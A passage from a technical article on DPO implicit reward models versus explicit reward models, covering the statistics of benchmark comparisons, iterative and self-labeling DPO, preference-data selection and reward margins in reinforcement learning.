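A test set is a sample of the possible pairs. With $n$ independent pairs and a true accuracy of $p$, the measured accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 75% accuracy on 100 pairs, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points. If the errors of two such models were independent, the gap between them would have a standard error of 6.1 points, and a gap of 3 points would need about 1,600 pairs to be significant at the 5% level.

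Both models usually score the same pairs, which allows a more sensitive test. Pairs that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which model is better. If $b$ is the number of pairs that only the first model gets right and $c$ the number that only the second does, the gap and its standard error are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

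A 3-point gap becomes significant at about 640 pairs if the models disagree on 15% of them, and at about 210 if they disagree on only 5%. A test needs roughly twice as many pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting such a gap. The calculation requires each model's result on every pair, which published tables of averages don't include. Lambert and colleagues released their scores for every response, so anyone can run the paired test on RewardBench.

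The paper reports no error bars, on the grounds that repeated evaluations of a model vary little. That accounts for noise from rerunning the same pairs, but not for noise from the choice of pairs. For Tülu 2 DPO 70B, the section sizes imply a standard error of about 0.7 points on the overall score. The true error is probably a little higher, because the 984 code pairs use the same 164 problems in six programming languages. ArmoRM's lead of nearly 13 points is far larger than this error, but the 1.3-point difference between StableLM 2 12B Chat and Tülu 2 DPO 70B could easily be chance.

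Scores on individual subsets are much less certain. Two subsets have fewer than 40 pairs. The four main sections contain 23 subsets, so if two equally good models were compared on each one, about one difference would look significant at the 5% level by chance. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat's 16-point lead over ArmoRM on one LLMBar subset is about three standard errors, so it is probably real, but a 5-point lead there would be weak evidence of a difference.

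Random variation between training runs adds error that more test pairs don't reduce. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-7B on Arena, in-distribution accuracy was 81.2% for the implicit models and 79.1% for the explicit ones, with standard deviations across the three seeds of 3.7 and 3.3 points. The 2.1-point gap is smaller than its standard error of 2.9 points. For Mistral-7B trained on HH-RLHF, the explicit models' lead of 4.9 points on other datasets is more than five times its standard error.

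### What each design can show

Training both types of model on the same pairs from the same starting model gives the strongest evidence about the scoring method. Razin and colleagues used the same settings for both types, which isolates the method but may suit one type better. Lin and colleagues tuned each type separately, which comes closer to what a developer would get from each. The explicit models' lead on unfamiliar responses to familiar kinds of prompts is convincing because it appears under both approaches. The gap on math and code changes sign with the training data, so it supports a claim about those datasets only. Repeating the comparison with new datasets and starting models strengthens such a claim more than adding seeds does.

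Comparing two released models from the same family controls for fewer variables. The Tülu 3 models differ by 8.2 points in best-of-4 accuracy on RMGAP, but Malik and colleagues changed explicit models' scores by similar amounts by varying only the preference data or the starting checkpoint. The difference is good evidence that one released model scores outputs better on that test, but only weak evidence about the cause. The Tülu 2.5 comparison on RM-Bench is stronger evidence because the implicit and explicit models have matching preference data and the implicit models score higher on all four datasets.

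An open leaderboard supports the narrowest conclusions about scoring methods. Lin and colleagues point out that such benchmarks don't control the training data, so the same test pairs may be familiar to one model and new to another. A high score for a single DPO policy shows that implicit scoring can work well on those pairs, but averaging over all the DPO policies on the list would not show how well it works in general, because the list is not a representative sample. However, a developer who only needs to pick a scorer for best-of-N sampling doesn't need to know why one model leads, and the leaderboard is a sensible place to start if its prompts and responses resemble the developer's own.

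## What the difference changes in training and selection

Lower accuracy matters more in some uses of a reward model than in others. When Lin and colleagues trained policies on labels from both types of reward model, the explicit model's labels produced the better policy. But an implicit reward model can improve the policy it comes from, especially with a correction for length, and its scores can also help select training pairs.

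### Labeling new data with iterative DPO

Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, often from other models. As the policy changes, its own responses resemble that set less and less, so the pairs carry little information about the mistakes it now makes. Iterative DPO collects new pairs as training goes on. Lin and colleagues ran it as follows:

1. Train a policy with DPO on the original preference pairs.
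2. Choose a scorer, either an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs or the log-ratio of the policy from step 1.
3. Sample eight responses from the current policy to each prompt in a new set.
4. Label the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.
5. Train the policy with DPO on these new pairs, then return to step 3 with the same scorer.

The experiments started from the instruction-tuned Gemma-2B and used UltraFeedback for the original pairs. The table shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, which is how often an automated judge prefers the policy's answers to GPT-4's, adjusted for differences in length.

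| Labels | Starting model | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 5.88 | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| Implicit | 5.88 | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

Two rounds with explicit labels added 3.8 percentage points, and two rounds with implicit labels added 1.0. Only the source of the labels differs between the rows, so the comparison directly tests how the accuracy gap affects training. However, it is a single run of one small model, without error estimates. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 12% has a standard error of roughly one point. The gain from implicit labels could therefore be chance, and the 2.7-point difference between the two rows is suggestive but not conclusive. The setup also puts implicit models at a disadvantage, because both the prompts and the responses are new, and the same researchers had found implicit models less accurate on unfamiliar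 data.

### A policy that labels its own samples

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, obtained much larger gains from implicit labels. (They are a different group from the Chen, Malladi and colleagues who measured ranking accuracy.) Their method, DICE, starts from a public policy already trained with DPO. In each round, the policy writes 16 responses per prompt, and the scorer is the log-ratio between the current policy and the previous one. The scorer therefore changes every round, whereas Lin and colleagues kept theirs fixed. DICE also subtracts a length penalty and mixes in pairs from the original preference data.

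The next table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one and two rounds.

| Further training | Zephyr 7B beta | Llama-3-8B-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 18.2 |
| Original pairs again | 13.4, then 5.0 | 20.2, then 21.0 |
| New pairs, with the starting model prompted as a judge | 15.4, then 14.1 | 20.3, then 21.8 |
| New pairs, with implicit labels (DICE) | 19.0, then 20.7 | 25.1, then 27.6 |

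The implicit labels were clearly more useful than another pass over the old pairs, and more useful than asking the model to grade answers from 0 to 5. The researchers tuned beta for every method on AlpacaEval 2 itself, so all the win rates may be slightly too high. But both DICE policies improved on Arena-Hard, a separate set of 500 technical questions, one from 10.2 to 18.5 and the other from 22.3 to 39.1.

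None of these policies trained on explicit labels, so the experiment doesn't contradict the result with Gemma-2B. It shows that implicit labels can be better than no new labels, while Lin and colleagues tested whether explicit labels are better than implicit ones.

The length penalty accounts for much of the gain. Without it, the responses that DICE labeled as chosen were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, although the UltraFeedback pairs behind the initial DPO training show almost no such difference. Chen and colleagues searched for the penalty per character that brings the average difference as close to zero as possible. They then tested the penalty and the mixing separately on Zephyr, with one round of training:

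| Length penalty | Only new pairs | Half new, half original pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 15.9 |
| Fitted | 18.9 | 19.0 |
| Twice the fitted value | 14.4 | 14.9 |

With neither addition, the implicit labels raised the win rate by only 0.6 points, close to the 0.9 points that Gemma-2B gained in its first round with implicit labels. Lin and colleagues do not describe a length penalty, so length bias may partly explain why their implicit labels helped so little. Researchers could test this by running both kinds of label through the same procedure, each with its own fitted penalty.

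Chen and colleagues compared the two types of scorer directly, without training policies on the results. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's responses, the implicit model matched GPT-4o's labels 69.8% of the time. An explicit model with the same starting model and training data matched them 62.4% of the time, and another explicit model, trained on 555,000 pairs, 65.6%. The 7.4-point gap between the first two models is probably too large to be sampling error.

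However, the choice of pairs favors the implicit model. The pairs came from DICE's training set, so each consists of the responses that the implicit model, after the length penalty, had ranked best and worst out of 16. A scorer is usually more accurate when its scores are far apart, and an explicit model would have had the same advantage on pairs chosen by its own scores. Randomly chosen pairs from the same samples would make a fairer test. The researchers conclude only that an implicit model has advantages on its own policy's text, while explicit models do better across a wider range of tasks when preference data are plentiful.

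### What a policy can learn from its own labels

It is odd that self-labeling works at all, since a DPO policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward. The explanation is that DICE replaces the reference model in each round. Suppose the first round of DPO reaches the ideal policy $\pi_0$ for a reward $r$. The next round uses $\pi_0$ as its reference model and labels responses with the same reward, so its ideal policy is

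$$\pi_1(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{2r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This is the solution to the original problem with half the beta. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the probability of C would rise from 0.53 to 0.80. The change adds no information about anyone's preferences and only moves the policy further in the same direction.

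Real training differs from this ideal. The first round of DPO stops well short of the optimum. New samples let the loss act on responses that the policy now generates, and Chen and colleagues suspect this is one of the main sources of their gain. The original pairs in the mixture also add outside labels.

Errors build up by the same algebra. If the implicit reward overrates a response by 0.05 and beta is 0.1, each round multiplies the response's relative probability by an extra factor of 1.65, or about 4.5 over three rounds. A fixed explicit model would also repeat its errors, but they may differ from the policy's, so its labels can sometimes correct the policy. Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds and warn that a poorly trained implicit model can make the procedure collapse.

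### Choosing training pairs by reward gap

An inaccurate scorer does less harm when it only selects pairs that already have labels, because a scoring error then wastes a place in the training set but doesn't reverse a preference label.

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) use an existing Llama 3 policy and its reference model to compute a gap for each preference pair, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. They keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps and train a different model on them. They argue that a policy learns little from a pair with a large gap, because the DPO gradient shrinks as the margin grows.

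That argument fits the method only loosely. The gradient depends on the margins of the model being trained, and those are all zero at the start of DPO. The method also ranks gaps by their signed value, so pairs that the selecting policy puts in the wrong order come first. If that policy misorders more than 10% of the dataset, as most implicit models do on unfamiliar data, it misorders every selected pair. Some of these pairs will be hard cases, and others may have the wrong label. The researchers call negative gaps undesirable for that reason, but they don't remove them.

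The method still does well in their experiments. They trained explicit reward models from Gemma-2-2B and tested them on RewardBench, and trained DPO policies from Tülu 3 8B SFT and tested them on AlpacaEval 2. The competing rules include ZIP, which favors text that compresses poorly; DiverseEvol, which favors dissimilar examples; and SDPO, which favors pairs with large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty.

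| Task | Dataset | Smallest gaps | Random 10% | Best competing rule | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy | SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| Reward model accuracy | Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 73.6 | 78.1 |
| Reward model accuracy | UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 72.9 | 73.9 |
| Reward model accuracy | RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 76.1 | 75.6 |
| DPO win rate | SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.2 | 17.8 |
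| DPO win rate | Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.7 | 18.1 |
| DPO win rate | UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 17.8 | 18.4 |
| DPO win rate | RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.3 | 18.7 |

Selecting the pairs with the smallest gaps beat random selection in every row of the results. For DPO, training on this tenth of the data worked about as well as training on all of it, or better. For reward models, the full dataset was ahead on three of the four datasets. Qi and colleagues write that their reward models surpass those trained on the full data in over 67.5% of cases, but this holds in only 11 of the 20 cases in their table. The method is weakest on reasoning. On Skywork, accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning section was 61.4% with the smallest gaps, 63.4% with random pairs and 83.5% with the full dataset.

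The 2026 revision of the paper adds a test that selects the longest 10% of Skywork pairs. This gave 73.0% overall, so length explains only part of the improvement over random selection. The revision also includes timings for DPO on Skywork: scoring, selecting and training took 83 minutes in total, compared with 126 minutes for training on the full dataset.

None of the competing rules uses an explicit model's reward gap, so the experiments can't show whether an implicit score works better for this purpose. The exact scorer may not matter much, since three different pairs of policy and reference model led to overall accuracies between 74.9 and 75.9%.

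### Reward margins and the speed of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses the size of each score as well as the order. To see how, consider a policy that can adjust the logit of each complete response to a prompt independently. Leaving out the KL penalty and a constant factor, gradient ascent on the expected reward changes the probability of response $y$ at the rate

$$\frac{d\pi(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)^2\big[r(y) - V\big] - \pi(y)\sum_{y'} \pi(y')^2\big[r(y') - V\big],$$

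where $V$ is the policy's average reward on that prompt. A bound of this form, with a further term for the KL penalty, appears in the proofs of *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), by Razin and other co-authors.

Every term in the policy gradient contains the difference between a response's reward and the average reward. Suppose a policy produces a correct response 10% of the time and an incorrect one 90% of the time. If the correct response scores 1 and the incorrect one 0, the probability of the correct response initially rises at a rate of 0.016. If they score 0.55 and 0.45, the rate is 0.0016. Both scorers have perfect accuracy, but the policy initially improves a tenth as fast with the second. Researchers often describe this as a problem of low reward variance, because the expected squared margin between two sampled responses is twice the variance of the reward.

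A developer can correct a uniformly small scale by multiplying all the scores. That doesn't help when a scorer separates some responses widely and leaves the ones that the policy actually writes close together. The normalized margins of Razin and colleagues, which the previous section explained, don't depend on the overall scale. The full results are:

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
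|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | In-distribution | 1.014 | 0.813 |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 0.976 | 0.763 |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 0.807 | 0.726 |
| RewardMATH | In-distribution | 1.602 | 1.377 |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 1.667 | 1.035 |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 0.755 | 0.604 |

In the first row, the implicit margin is 20% smaller. If the same held for responses sampled from a policy during training, the formula would predict that learning starts about 20% more slowly, a modest slowdown. A higher learning rate might make up for it, and some reinforcement learning algorithms rescale the rewards for each prompt to a common spread anyway. Razin and colleagues measured these margins on fixed test pairs rather than on samples from a policy in training, so it is uncertain how much the smaller margins would slow a real run.

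Reinforcement learning on a DPO policy's own implicit reward, with the original reference model and the same beta, would not change the policy, because it is already optimal for that objective. The reward is useful for training a different policy, or when new outcomes keep updating the scorer, as in PRIME.

### When accuracy predicts the result

RewardBench 2 provides the most extensive evidence on whether a reward model's accuracy matters in use. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers from Tülu 3 8B SFT, on seven benchmarks covering math, code, factual questions and instruction following. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the average result of its choices was 0.87, so a more accurate reward model usually picks better answers in best-of-N sampling.

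Accuracy predicted the outcome of policy training much less well. The researchers ran PPO on the same starting model with 17 reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks, and a version trained with DPO on the preference data they used for their reward models averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models gave worse policies, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all produced policies about as good as the DPO version, as long as they suited the policy being trained.

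Some of the most accurate reward models failed to improve the policy on these benchmarks. They were built from Llama 3.1 Instruct, a different starting model from the policy's, and changing the strength of the KL penalty did not close the gap. Results also fell sharply when the reward model's training prompts came from a different source than the PPO prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a strong reward model's recipe to their own starting model instead of downloading the highest-scoring reward model.

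A 3-point deficit in accuracy could therefore matter for best-of-N and make no visible difference after PPO. This is an extrapolation, because the PPO runs used explicit reward models, and an implicit one may differ in its margins and errors. An implicit model has a suitable origin if it and the policy were both trained from the same fine-tuned model. An explicit model trained from that same model also has a suitable origin, so this is an advantage over downloaded reward models but not over explicit reward models in general.

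The PPO results also come from the best checkpoint of each run. If a policy improved and then got worse as it exploited errors in the reward model, the reported result would show only the improvement.

### Over-optimization without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its policies can also get worse as training continues. Zephyr's win rate fell from 13.4 to 5.0 in a second round of training on its original pairs, well below the 12.7 it had before the extra training began. Using the first-round policy as the new reference model did not prevent the drop. Chen and colleagues attribute it to overfitting and to pairs that no longer resembled the policy's own responses. Llama-3-8B-DPO kept improving slightly with the same training, so policies evidently differ in how much training they can take before they get worse.

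The DPO loss can keep falling during such a decline, because it is computed only on the training pairs. The implicit reward doesn't reveal the decline either. Its average over the policy's own responses is beta times the KL divergence from the reference model, so it rises as the policy moves away from that model, whether the answers get better or worse. A developer who tracked this average through Zephyr's second round could have seen it climb while the win rate collapsed. Detecting the decline requires a measure from outside the policy, such as human comparisons of new samples or scores from a separately trained reward model.
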